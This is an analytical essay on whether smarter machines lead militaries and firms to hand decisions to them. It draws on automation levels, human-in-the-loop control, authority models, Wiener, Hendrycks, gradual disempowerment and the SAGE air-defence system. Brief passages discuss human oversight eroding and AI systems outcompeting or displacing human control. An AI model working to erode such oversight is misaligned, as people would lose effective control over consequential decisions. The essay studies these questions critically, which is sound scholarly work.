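# Does greater machine intelligence lead armies and companies to hand decisions to machines?

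## What the claim says and how to tell who decides

Delegation to machines means letting a device or computer program make a decision that a person in an organisation would otherwise make, such as whether to fire on an aircraft, whether to lend a customer money or when to sell a share. Armed forces and companies have used computers for such decisions since the late 1950s. Over the same period, writers from the mathematician Norbert Wiener to present-day AI researchers have claimed that delegation spreads as machines become more intelligent, and some add that it will spread whether or not anybody intends it. Machine intelligence here means how well a machine performs tasks that need perception, prediction, planning or learning, and how wide a range of those tasks it can perform.

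People on both sides of the argument tend to shift between a modest and a drastic version of the claim. The two versions need different evidence, so it helps to separate them first.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that intelligence makes delegation *possible*, since nobody can hand a job to a machine that cannot do it. This is false, or at least trivial, for very simple decisions, because a land mine needs only a pressure plate to determine when it explodes. The version worth testing concerns decisions that require some judgement, such as telling an airliner from a bomber. Evidence that organisations regularly handed such decisions to machines they knew to be bad at them would count against it. Something else, perhaps cost or speed, would then be determining whether they delegated.

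A stronger version is that intelligence makes delegation *more likely*. If the same kind of organisation uses a better machine for the same kind of decision, the machine will usually end up with more authority. It would take several counterexamples to refute this. These would be much better machines that got no more authority than their predecessors, or large transfers of authority without a matching gain in capability.

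The effect of greater machine intelligence is hard to isolate because missiles got faster and paperwork multiplied in the same decades that computers improved. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why armed forces want machines that act without a remote operator: the radio link may fail or be jammed by the enemy, events may move too fast, and there may be too many robots for the available operators. Any of these reasons could justify using a machine even if it judges worse than a person.

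The drastic version is that machine intelligence makes delegation *unavoidable*. In principle, a single organisation could refute this if it had a capable machine, faced rivals who used theirs, and still kept the decision in human hands or took it back. In practice, a defender can always say that the transfer will come later, because the claim sets no date. A company's refusal for a year is therefore weak evidence against the claim, while an army's refusal for forty years under pressure is strong evidence. If an organisation's leadership planned and announced a transfer, the case may support the "more likely" version, but it does little to support the idea that decisions drift to machines against everyone's intentions.

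### Intelligence, independence and authority

Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, lists three meanings: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision being automated. These vary independently. To tell who decides, it is more useful to separate how intelligent the machine is, how much it does unaided, and how much authority people have given it.

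A mine works entirely unaided but has almost no intelligence. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, puts it in the same class as toasters and old mechanical thermostats. A chess program that advises a player may be far stronger than the player, yet it cannot move a piece. Authority and independence can also occur separately. A program that watches ten thousand sensors overnight and rings a bell for the engineer works unaided but makes no decisions. A points table that a bank clerk fills in by hand determines the outcome if the clerk may not overrule the total.

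Official rules do not always follow the everyday meaning of these words either. The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons (annotated in Scharre 2023) does not cover mines, although a mine kills without anybody choosing the victim.

Van Diggelen and colleagues use a series of naval examples to examine whether a machine or the person who deployed it makes the decision. A guided torpedo that hits its target only carries out a decision that people made at launch. A smart mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship is a less clear case. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat has real room to interpret its orders. The researchers admit that there is no sharp boundary between these cases and that placing a machine on the spectrum takes expert judgement. Still, the examples suggest a role for intelligence, because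 the vaguer the order, the more capable the machine has to be to act on it sensibly. That fits the weakest version of the claim quite well.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, represents an AI system's authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The system produces evidence, a recommendation and a statement of its own confidence, and the organisation sets the weight separately. At 0 the organisation follows its own independently validated procedure, at 1 it follows the AI system, and in between it blends the two. The weight depends mainly on the system's validated record and on the risk involved, so the system cannot gain authority by reporting more confidence. Blending makes sense for a quantity such as the share of a portfolio to put into bonds, but it makes less sense for a missile launch, which cannot be done partially.

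### Advice, approval and veto

A decision-support system is a program that informs or advises a person, who then decides. In decision automation, the program's output takes effect without a person choosing it case by case. Military writers draw finer distinctions, based on a person's place in a loop that runs from detection to action. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines three cases. With a human *in* the loop, the machine does part of the job and then stops until a person takes a positive step. With a human *on* the loop, the machine continues without waiting, but a person can intervene. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody authorises the action or supervises it.

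The best-known scale is older and has nothing to do with weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They set out ten ways of dividing the work between operator and computer, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does | Kind of arrangement |
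|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | No delegation |
| 2 | Lists the options | Decision support |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Decision support |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Decision support, human in the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Decision automation, human on the loop |
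| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Decision automation; on the loop only if the person can still stop the action |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | As at level 7 |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own program calls for a report | As at level 7 |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | Decision automation, human out of the loop |

The important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the operator is asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the missile launches or the loan is void. The same computer could run the same calculation at both levels, which is another reason not to judge a machine's intelligence by its place on the scale.

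However, a single number for a whole system doesn't show how much each part of the work is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

Consider a warship whose radar picks up an aircraft:

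- **Acquiring information.** The radar sweeps the sky, and a program joins the echoes into a track with a position, a height and a speed.
- **Analysing it.** The program checks whether the aircraft is descending, whether it answers an identification signal and whether it is flying along an airline route, then attaches a label such as "hostile" or "unknown".
- **Choosing.** Somebody or something picks between firing, sending a radio warning and waiting.
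- **Acting.** The missile leaves the launcher and steers to its target.

Suppose the navy automates the first two stages completely and leaves the choice to the captain. According to the rulebook, the captain decides. But the aircraft is too far away to see, so the captain sees only a labeled symbol on a screen. If the label is wrong, the captain may well make the wrong choice, despite having full authority over it. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore extend their concern beyond weapons to programs that only sort contacts into friendly and hostile, because people further down the chain may use force based on the sorting.

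The two middle stages can also merge. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the four stages to information-processing jobs and treats analysing and choosing together as matching an action to a set of input conditions. A program that learns the match directly, from application form to "approve" or "refuse", leaves no intermediate finding for a person to weigh. The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Scharre describes as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The phrase does not specify a stage or a level, so it does not by itself show which decisions people have kept.

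### The right to decide and the power to decide

The captain's problem is an old one in the study of organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. For machines, effective control means the practical ability to understand, change or stop a decision in the time available. Their model is about company boards and managers, but it shows how control over decisions can move while the formal right to make them stays in place.

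A superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike from outside. The superior finds out what the projects are really worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Finding out costs each of them effort. If the superior has found out, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she has not and he has, she accepts his proposal, because picking blind could land her with something far worse. His proposal is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences fit hers. Her expected payoff is therefore

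*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. She should keep investigating until the cost of a little more investigation equals what it brings in, which is (1 − *αe*)*B*.

Replacing the subordinate with a program goes a step beyond what Aghion and Tirole did. Suppose *α* is 0.8. If the program finds the answer half the time, looking into the matter herself is worth 0.6*B* to the superior. If a better program finds it 95% of the time, looking is worth only 0.24*B*. So she looks less, without being lazy or giving up her right to overrule any proposal, and the program's proposal is carried out more and more often.

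This is probably the clearest mechanism by which delegation could happen without anyone intending it, but its limits count against the drastic version of the claim. A superior gains more from checking when *B* is high, so she should keep checking the decisions that matter most to her. She also gains more when *α* is low, meaning that the program's favoured answers often suit her badly. The model assumes that accepting a proposal unread beats doing nothing. That assumption fails where a bad proposal could be ruinous, and refusing to act on unchecked proposals then becomes the sensible policy. At least half of the original paper concerns how to motivate a subordinate who might not bother to investigate, a problem with no obvious counterpart in software.

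Aghion and Tirole also list conditions, including overload and urgency, that shift real authority to subordinates even when the subordinates have not improved. For example, an outside examiner who first gets involved when the thesis is finished has little choice except to pass it. Writing about the military, van Diggelen and colleagues identify the same two requirements for control, time and information. A person who lacks either does not control the machine, whatever the official procedure is. They recommend making as many of the difficult choices as possible beforehand, when there is time to think, and keeping live control for late corrections. However, people who choose beforehand know less about the situation that will arise.

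A similar problem arises in human-on-the-loop arrangements, which match what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior can stop the work later, but stopping it has drawbacks. She will step in only when the loss she would avoid outweighs them. A supervisor who never stops the machine may therefore be satisfied with it, or may find the drawbacks of stopping it too great. You can't tell which from the record of interventions alone.

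The label "human in the loop" can mislead, as two Ukrainian systems show. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, the Avengers platform identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, and people validate the targets. The Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming drones without approval for each one. On paper, only Avengers keeps a human in the loop. But 12,000 a week is about one every 50 seconds around the clock, and the article raises the possibility that validation at such volumes exists in name only. The figure does not prove this, since a large enough staff could share the work. Even with enough time, people may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

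### Four questions for any case

Testing the claim on an actual air-defence computer or lending program takes four questions.

1. **How capable was the machine, compared with its predecessor and with people?** Both comparisons are necessary, because a program can be a huge advance on the last one and still do worse than an experienced clerk. It also helps to know what sort of program it was. An expert system applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists, for instance "if the applicant has missed two payments, ask for a guarantor". Its builders can usually trace an output to the rules behind it, but the program is brittle, meaning that it fails in situations they did not foresee. A learning system is a program whose behaviour its makers fit to data, such as the outcomes of past loans, instead of writing it out as rules. It can pick up patterns that no specialist has put into words,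 and it is brittle in its own way when new cases differ from the data.

2. **Which decision moved?** "The computer decides" is nearly always too coarse. van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the use of a weapon into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war down to the attack itself. A useful answer specifies the stage and the level, and says whether formal authority moved, or effective control, or both.

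3. **What caused the move?** The machine may have become better at the job. The time for the decision may also have shrunk, the number of cases may have outgrown the staff, or a rival may have gone first. A rough check is to ask whether the organisation would have handed over the decision to a machine no better than the previous one. If it would have, intelligence did not do the work.

4. **Did the organisation keep the arrangement, widen it or withdraw it?** The reason for a withdrawal matters as much as the fact. If an army switches off a machine because it turned out to be worse than the brochure promised, the link between intelligence and authority survives intact. A machine that did the job well, and lost the decision anyway, is much harder for the claim to absorb.

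## The arguments that smarter machines end up deciding, and the replies

Writers who expect machines to take over decisions give quite different reasons, some of which would hold even if the machines were not very intelligent. The oldest reason is that people cannot control a machine that acts faster than they can think.

### Machines that outrun their supervisors

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this argument in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959. He was answering a common reassurance of the time, that people can always step in and change course because nothing comes out of a machine that they have not put into it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that people may well come to understand any machine they build, but warned that they may understand it too late. Understanding cars doesn't help a driver if his car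 reaches the wall before he can see it and brake. Wiener added that this can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operator, as long as it is quicker.

Learning makes the problem worse. Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. The learning program also reviewed the record of past games from time to time and looked for the weights that best matched winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had written it. He had chosen the factors, but he could no longer foresee the program's tactics, or even how it would weight those factors.

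An off switch offers limited protection, because the operator also has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory example does not fit an argument about speed well, since the owner had half a year to notice the bottles piling up. The damage came from a badly chosen goal and an inattentive owner. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", which people can presumably reduce.

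Wiener's military example is better. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score even as the country was destroyed.

Wiener also thought that intelligence and obedience conflict directly. A slave owner wants his slave to be both clever and obedient, and Wiener supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome had ended up controlling their duller masters. This argument comes closest to the drastic version of the claim, but it is the weakest part of the lecture because the checkers program, unlike the Greek slaves, had no interests of its own.

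Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, rejected the idea that smarter machines end up making the decisions. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's view that a machine can do nothing until somebody shows it how, so people's understanding has to grow ahead of the machine's abilities. Samuel explained that the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. In draft comments on an early Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

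Samuel has a reasonable answer to the slave analogy but none to the point about time, which he more or less concedes when he explains why he lost. If the program does years of human analysis in a few seconds, no human can check that analysis before the next move.

Forty years later the military writer Thomas Adams extended the argument from speed to numbers. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) argued that coming weapons would be too fast, small and numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for people to follow. The US Navy's Phalanx gun could by then find, track and fire at incoming missiles on its own. Of the reasons Adams gave, only complexity has much to do with machine intelligence. A thousand small drones outnumber their operators however intelligent the drones are, as armies have seen in the wars since 2023. Intelligence matters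 here mainly because a swarm is not worth releasing if it cannot tell a tank from a tractor.

### Rivals who do not wait

Speed becomes a stronger argument once there is an opponent. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, a column for librarians, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1993) expected pilotless aircraft and missiles to fight each other within seconds or even milliseconds, with victory going to the side with the most capable and reliable electronics and software. A human crew would be a handicap in any case, because the body cannot survive the sharpest turns. An officer who needs five seconds to approve a shot cannot take part in an exchange that lasts one second, so Kurzweil's prediction strongly suggests that whoever keeps a person in the loop will lose, though he never quite claims this.

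Kurzweil still expected people to matter. He thought that for the next half century the outcome of wars would depend on which society had the better engineers and engineering librarians. In this view, pilots no longer make the decisions, but engineers make many of them earlier, during design. Later military writers are more worried. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* discusses "hyperwar", fighting in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent.

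The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks turned the argument into a general theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, since developers build many kinds, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Companies and armies that let their systems act with less supervision get work done faster and more cheaply, so they grow or others copy them. An executive who dislikes the result can refuse to take part, but then the company falls behind one whose executive has fewer scruples. This is probably the best argument for the drastic version, because it explains how delegation could spread even if most of the people involved didn't want it to.

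The argument from competition is stronger where competition removes the losers quickly. A shop with bad prices finds out within weeks, but an army may go decades without fighting an equal, and in the meantime it can keep a poor arrangement going, with or without computers. Competition also favours automation only where automation gives better results, which it does not always do. Burck made this point in replying to two academics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned in the journal Science that the computer's neat answers would tempt people to give up their responsibilities. He argued that nothing would expose a company to smart competitors more than leaving its judgement to a machine.

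Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, recalls that American planners in the 1960s expected radar and guided missiles to make pilots' skill in close combat unimportant. The services largely stopped teaching specialised air-combat tactics and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, the Navy and the Air Force each lost one aircraft for every two they destroyed. The Air Force responded by improving its missiles and aircraft. The Navy blamed its training and set up the TOPGUN school. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy destroyed more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force did no better than before.

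The two services flew different missions, so this was not a controlled experiment. It does show that an armed force gave human skill less priority because of a forecast, and suffered as a result. But the missiles of the 1960s worked poorly, so we can't conclude from this case what happens when the machines work well.

Herr's other main example is meant to cover that case, but it has held up less well. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of people and computers. For some years a person with a fairly simple program could beat a chess supercomputer, and novices who handled their programs well beat grandmasters who did not. Herr correctly concluded that a computer has to outperform a person *with* a computer before it can take over. But chess engines have since become so strong that it is doubtful whether a human partner still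 adds anything.

Herr has another reply, which applies even if the machines are capable. He argues that the better an enemy is at breaking into computers, the riskier it is to rely on weapons with nobody aboard to notice that something is wrong. He calls this the cyber-autonomy paradox. Competition with such an enemy gives an army a reason to keep people close to the fighting, though having them there would not help against every attack.

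The political scientist James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, questions whether speed deserves so much attention. The American military theorist John Boyd described combat as a loop of observing, orienting oneself, deciding and acting. Soldiers often conclude from this that the faster side wins. Johnson thinks Boyd cared most about orientation, in which a commander draws on experience, culture and fresh information to make sense of what he sees. A quicker computer does not help anyone decide which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when to seek peace. The main decisions in a war can take weeks even when a missile duel within it lasts milliseconds.

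Johnson doubts that machines could be confined to tactics while people decide strategy. Tactical decisions have strategic effects, so a machine that only picks targets can still start a conflict that a government then has to end.

### Organisations that prefer obedience

In the arguments so far, people hand decisions to machines because the machines are faster or better. The philosopher Manuel DeLanda (1991) suggests that armies also do so because they have never much liked relying on their soldiers' judgement. *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* follows military organisation from the clockwork armies of the Thirty Years War to computerised battle management, and places "intelligent" missiles within a long transfer of mental work from people to machines. Drill taught soldiers to carry out orders without thinking about them, which is the only way a computer program can carry them out.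 On this account, an army may automate a decision mainly to shorten the chain between the order and the act.

The historian David Noble had found something similar in factories. His *Forces of Production* (1984) describes two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal parts, after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, which the US Air Force paid to develop, someone in an office described the path of the cutting tool in numbers, and the machine followed them. Industry chose numerical control. Noble argued that this was in large part because managers wanted to take control of the work away from machinists, and record-playback still depended on the machinists' skill.

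The usual answer to Noble is technical. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces, which a machinist could hardly cut accurately by hand, so there would have been no good performance to record. This explains the Air Force's interest rather well, but it is less convincing for ordinary workshops making ordinary parts, where Noble's explanation is still useful.

Whoever is right, the case fits poorly with the claim that intelligence drives delegation. The tool had practically no intelligence and followed a tape. Programmers in the office used it to take over another group of employees' decisions about how to cut the metal, so people still made those decisions.

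Computers can have the same effect in armies. A general who can watch a patrol on a live screen can give the orders that its lieutenant used to give. Johnson discusses such "tactical generals". This practice removes judgement from the front line, as DeLanda expects, but a human still makes the decisions.

Not all armies value obedience above everything else. Under mission command, senior officers set the goal and unit leaders choose how to reach it. Johnson points out that this can be faster than central control, because unit leaders don't have to wait for permission. Herr adds that the armed services admire bravery, skill and honour in people, and that such cultures change slowly. An institution's preferences can therefore slow the transfer of decisions to machines as well as speed it up.

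### Computers in the manager's office

Companies have a plainer motive, since managers are expensive. *Management in the 1980's*, a 1958 Harvard Business Review article by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, predicted that computers and mathematical methods would do to middle managers what scientific management had done to factory workers, taking planning away from them and making their jobs more routine. Large companies would become more centralised again. Here too, much of the authority would move up to people, because top managers would no longer need so many subordinates to collect and digest information.

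In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and artificial intelligence, divided decisions into two kinds. Programmed decisions, such as reordering office supplies, recur often enough for an organisation to have a procedure for them. Non-programmed decisions, such as choosing a new line of business, are new or badly defined. Computers were already taking over the first kind. Simon expected programs that imitate human problem-solving to handle the second, and he thought that within a few decades machines would be technically able to do any job in a company.

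There was some evidence for this even then. Burck describes how Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT broke the work of a trust's investment officer into steps, such as appraising the state of the market, and wrote them into a program. In several tests, the program predicted which shares the officer would choose for a portfolio and how many of each, with what Burck calls astonishing accuracy.

Simon did not conclude that managers would disappear. He argued that the division of jobs between people and machines depends on comparative advantage. If a computer is a hundred times better than a person at scheduling and only twice as good at calming an angry customer, a company with limited computing power should use it for scheduling. People may therefore keep some jobs that machines can do. This reply is weaker when computing is cheap, because a company can then buy a second machine for the customers.

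His dates were far too early. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by this in 1964. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the prediction. This is a reason to distrust anyone who derives a date from the argument from cost, but it does not refute the argument itself, which sets no deadline.

Johnson and Kobler raised a more basic objection, using the example of planning a road. A program can compute the best route from physical factors such as distance and slope, but it may ignore whether a road there would be ugly, and the neatness of its answer discourages people from asking. In Burck's article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser similarly complains that people expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can deal only with those its programmer anticipated. This was a fair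 criticism of the programs of 1964, but it applies less well to systems that learn from very large and varied data.

Burck himself thought the warnings were one-sided because they came from supposition, not experience. He also thought the pessimists had missed that programming a computer helps by forcing managers to state their problem far more carefully than they ever had before.

### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

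The road example suggests a broader reply, which the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a way to make predictions, by which they mean filling in any missing information. A decision also needs judgement about which outcomes are worth having and what is worth giving up for them. When something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap coffee increases the demand for milk. On this argument, better machines would make human judgement more important in war.

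Suppose a program estimates a 90% chance that a truck carries enemy fighters. Somebody still has to decide whether a 10% chance of killing a farmer and his family is acceptable. If the program can assess a thousand trucks a day and analysts used to assess ten, somebody has to make that decision a hundred times as often.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where the data are good and people can say clearly in advance what they want, as in much of logistics and administration. Command in battle usually meets neither condition.

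But judgement can matter more without people exercising it more often. The argument shows that somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome, but not that a person has to look at each truck. The staff could answer the question about trucks once and write "fire above 95%" into the program. If the cases are alike, that one judgement may cover thousands of machine decisions. Whether the rule is sensible depends on how much the trucks differ in ways the percentage does not capture, such as whether a wedding is nearby.

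Johnson goes further, arguing that machines cannot supply the judgement that command requires and that spreading AI through the forces will increase the need for people at every level. Data on nuclear war hardly exist, so a program would have to learn from simulations, the same difficulty Wiener had described with his war games. An enemy will also change the rules on purpose. Some of Johnson's argument rests on the systems of the time, which excelled at narrow tasks and games and learned from fixed data. Later general-purpose models fit that description less well. His point about the lack of nuclear data depends less on the kind of system used.

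Johnson also gives several reasons why people may give up the judgement he thinks they should keep. Tired soldiers with too much data will rely on the machine, and governments will fear falling behind their rivals. A program also shapes its user's choice by what it leaves off the screen. So his article mainly argues that delegation would be a mistake. Organisations make mistakes, so the article cannot be used to predict that they will refuse to delegate.

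Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to separate analysis from decision in a system. For soldiers supervising several robotic vehicles, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and treat the automation of decisions as a separate question. That keeps the choice with the operator, but he must make it using information the machine has already interpreted, like the captain who sees only a labelled symbol.

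### Losing the ability to take decisions back

Unlike the previous arguments, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a process in which nobody has to hand over a decision. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Votes and purchases give people some explicit control, and being needed gives them implicit control as well. That implicit control weakens as AI systems gradually replace human work. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens. The changes also reinforce one another, since wealth from automation buys political influence, which can then secure rules that favour more automation.

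Each step may be sensible for the organisation that takes it, and the argument does not require any AI system to seek power. That makes it hard to refute with single cases. One army or company can only provide evidence about the first link, that an organisation that relies on a machine loses the ability to manage without it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied control rooms in industries such as chemicals and steel. Her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. The operator is left with the hard parts of the work and gets less practice at running the plant by hand, which is needed only when something has already gone wrong.

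People are also poor at paying attention for long periods. Herr reports an Air Force experiment in which service members watched aircraft icons on a screen and judged whether they were flying towards or away from each other. Accuracy fell by about 5% for each further ten minutes, and was at 85% of its starting level when the task ended after forty minutes. A real supervisor may have to keep watch through an eight-hour shift in which nothing happens.

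Bainbridge's argument counts against handing over the routine work and keeping a person "just in case", because the person gradually loses the ability to take over. It could support either automating less or removing the operator altogether, since the operator no longer contributes much. Bainbridge concluded that a highly reliable automatic system may need the most spending on operator training, because operators get so little practice from the job. Herr similarly wants forces to train for fighting without their electronic systems. Organisations can therefore avoid dependence, but only by paying for skills they hope never to use, and such budgets are easy to cut.

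### A model of the choice

The arguments about speed, cost and responsibility pull in different directions, and a little arithmetic shows when each one wins. None of the writers above uses the following model. It is an illustration made for this comparison, with invented numbers. An organisation delegates a type of decision when

*e*ₘ · *L* + *a* < *e*ₕ · *L* + *d* + *w*.

Here *e*ₘ is the machine's error rate, *e*ₕ is the person's, and *L* is the loss from one error. On the machine's side, *a* is the loss from having no person answerable for the decision, including lawsuits, public anger and allies' loss of trust in the organisation. On the person's side, *d* is the loss from human delay and *w* is the cost of human labour. For simplicity, the machine's running costs are zero.

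| Decision | Machine: errors + *a* | Person: errors + *d* + *w* | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loan | 120 + 2 = 122 | 100 + 3 + 40 = 143 | Machine |
| Unidentified aircraft, time to spare | 40 + 200 = 240 | 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 | Person |
| Same aircraft, under attack | 40 + 200 = 240 | 100 + 300 + 1 = 401 | Machine |

In the loan example, a wrong decision costs the bank $2,000. The clerk is wrong in 5% of cases and the program in 6%, so errors cost $100 per application with the clerk and $120 with the program. But the clerk's time costs $40 per application, and a few customers go elsewhere while they wait. Counting both, the bank saves $21 per application by using the program, even though it makes more errors. This is one reason banks could automate lending before programs became highly intelligent. If each error cost more than $4,100, the clerk's extra accuracy would be worth more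 than the wages and lost business, and the bank should keep the clerk.

Now suppose that a warship must decide whether to shoot down an unidentified aircraft that might be an airliner. An error counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The officer is wrong 10% of the time and the machine only 4%. There is plenty of time to call the aircraft by radio or send a fighter to look. The navy still refuses the machine, because it assigns a loss of 200, on top of any loss from errors, to the possibility of killing a planeload of passengers with nobody answerable. It would refuse even a perfect machine, because 200 is already more than the officer's total of 102. The navy might accept the machine if a law made a named commander responsible for its decisions.

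The refusal depends on *a* increasing with the stakes. If an error caused a loss of 10,000 units and *a* stayed at 200, the totals would be 600 for the machine and 1,002 for the officer, and the navy should delegate. People who resist delegating grave decisions are in effect claiming that *a* grows at least roughly as fast as *L*. That is plausible for nuclear weapons but less obvious for, say, medical triage, where the public might come to accept a machine that plainly saves lives.

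In the third case the ship is under attack, and taking a minute to decide may sink it. The machine and the officer are the same as before, but *d* has risen from 1 to 300, which reverses the answer. The navy would now accept even a machine that is wrong 15% of the time, which is worse than its officer, because that machine's total would be 350 against the officer's 401. The machine would still make errors, as Patriot systems did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If the test is whether a worse machine would also have got the job, intelligence did not cause this transfer.

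A capable machine can also advise, and good advice lowers *e*ₕ. Suppose the officer reads the machine's assessment and errs 5% of the time instead of 10%. With a moderate delay cost of 150, the officer's total falls from 251 to 201, which is enough that the officer should decide instead of the machine. At the bank, if the program's advice reduces the clerk's errors from 5% to 4%, the clerk costs $123 per application and the program $122, which is nearly a tie. Better software therefore strengthens the case for the machine and the case for the advised person, and which case gains more depends on whether the person catches mistakes that the machine misses.

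If the person stops catching the machine's errors and approves everything, *e*ₕ becomes equal to *e*ₘ and the error terms cancel. The organisation should then delegate whenever *a* is less than *d* + *w*. It may keep paying the person just for a signature for a long time if that protects it from lawsuits, and outsiders will see a human in the loop, though that person has no effective control.

Loss of practice has the opposite effect to advice. If the bank's clerks have not assessed a loan by hand for years and would now be wrong 8% of the time, taking the decision back would cost the bank $81 per application instead of $21, even though the program has not improved.

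Rivals affect the model through *d*. Suppose the enemy strikes before the officer has decided in a fraction *p* of encounters, and each such strike causes a loss of 500. Then *d* is 500*p*. Against a slow enemy, *p* might be 0.2%, which gives the peacetime figure of 1. If the enemy automates and *p* rises to 60%, *d* rises to 300, and the navy delegates because its enemy has automated.

Two such navies can easily make each other worse off by automating. Each has a loss of 102 when both rely on officers and 240 when both have automated. Neither can then return to officers alone without raising its loss to 401. Whether both automate depends on how much the first to do so gains. If the gain is more than 138, each navy does better by automating, whatever the other does, and only an agreement that both can verify will hold them back. If it is less, each prefers to keep its officers as long as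 it believes the other will too.

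## Air-defence and nuclear-warning computers, 1958 to 1985

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an early test of the claim. It was a network of computer centres that the US Air Force began operating in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Few people would now call it intelligent, as its program followed fixed rules and learned nothing from experience, but it took over a great deal of work that people had done by hand.

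### How SAGE divided the work

Each SAGE direction centre defended one sector. The Boston sector, for example, stretched from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea. Three of the system's designers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, in *Sage*, described how it worked, and IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959) adds details about identification and guidance. A bomber approaching Boston would have set off these steps:

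| Step | What the computer did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting radar data | Received digital reports over telephone lines and placed them all on one map | Entered reports that arrived by voice |
| Tracking | Calculated the position and speed of each aircraft and passed its track to the next centre when it left the sector | Supervised the radar inputs and the tracks |
| Identifying | Compared tracks with flight plans and alerted staff when an aircraft left its course | Judged whether an unknown aircraft was hostile |
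| Assigning interceptors | Displayed the available weapons and the predicted points of interception | Chose a weapon and committed it |
| Guiding | Calculated a course, sent it to the interceptor or missile, and later helped aircraft return to base | Flew the aircraft and gave instructions by voice |

SAGE automated most of the work before and after the decision to attack, but left that decision to officers. Everett and colleagues explained that people still recognised some patterns faster than any computer of the time, and that identifying aircraft and committing weapons required tactical judgement. This fits the weakest version of the claim, since people kept the tasks the machine did badly.

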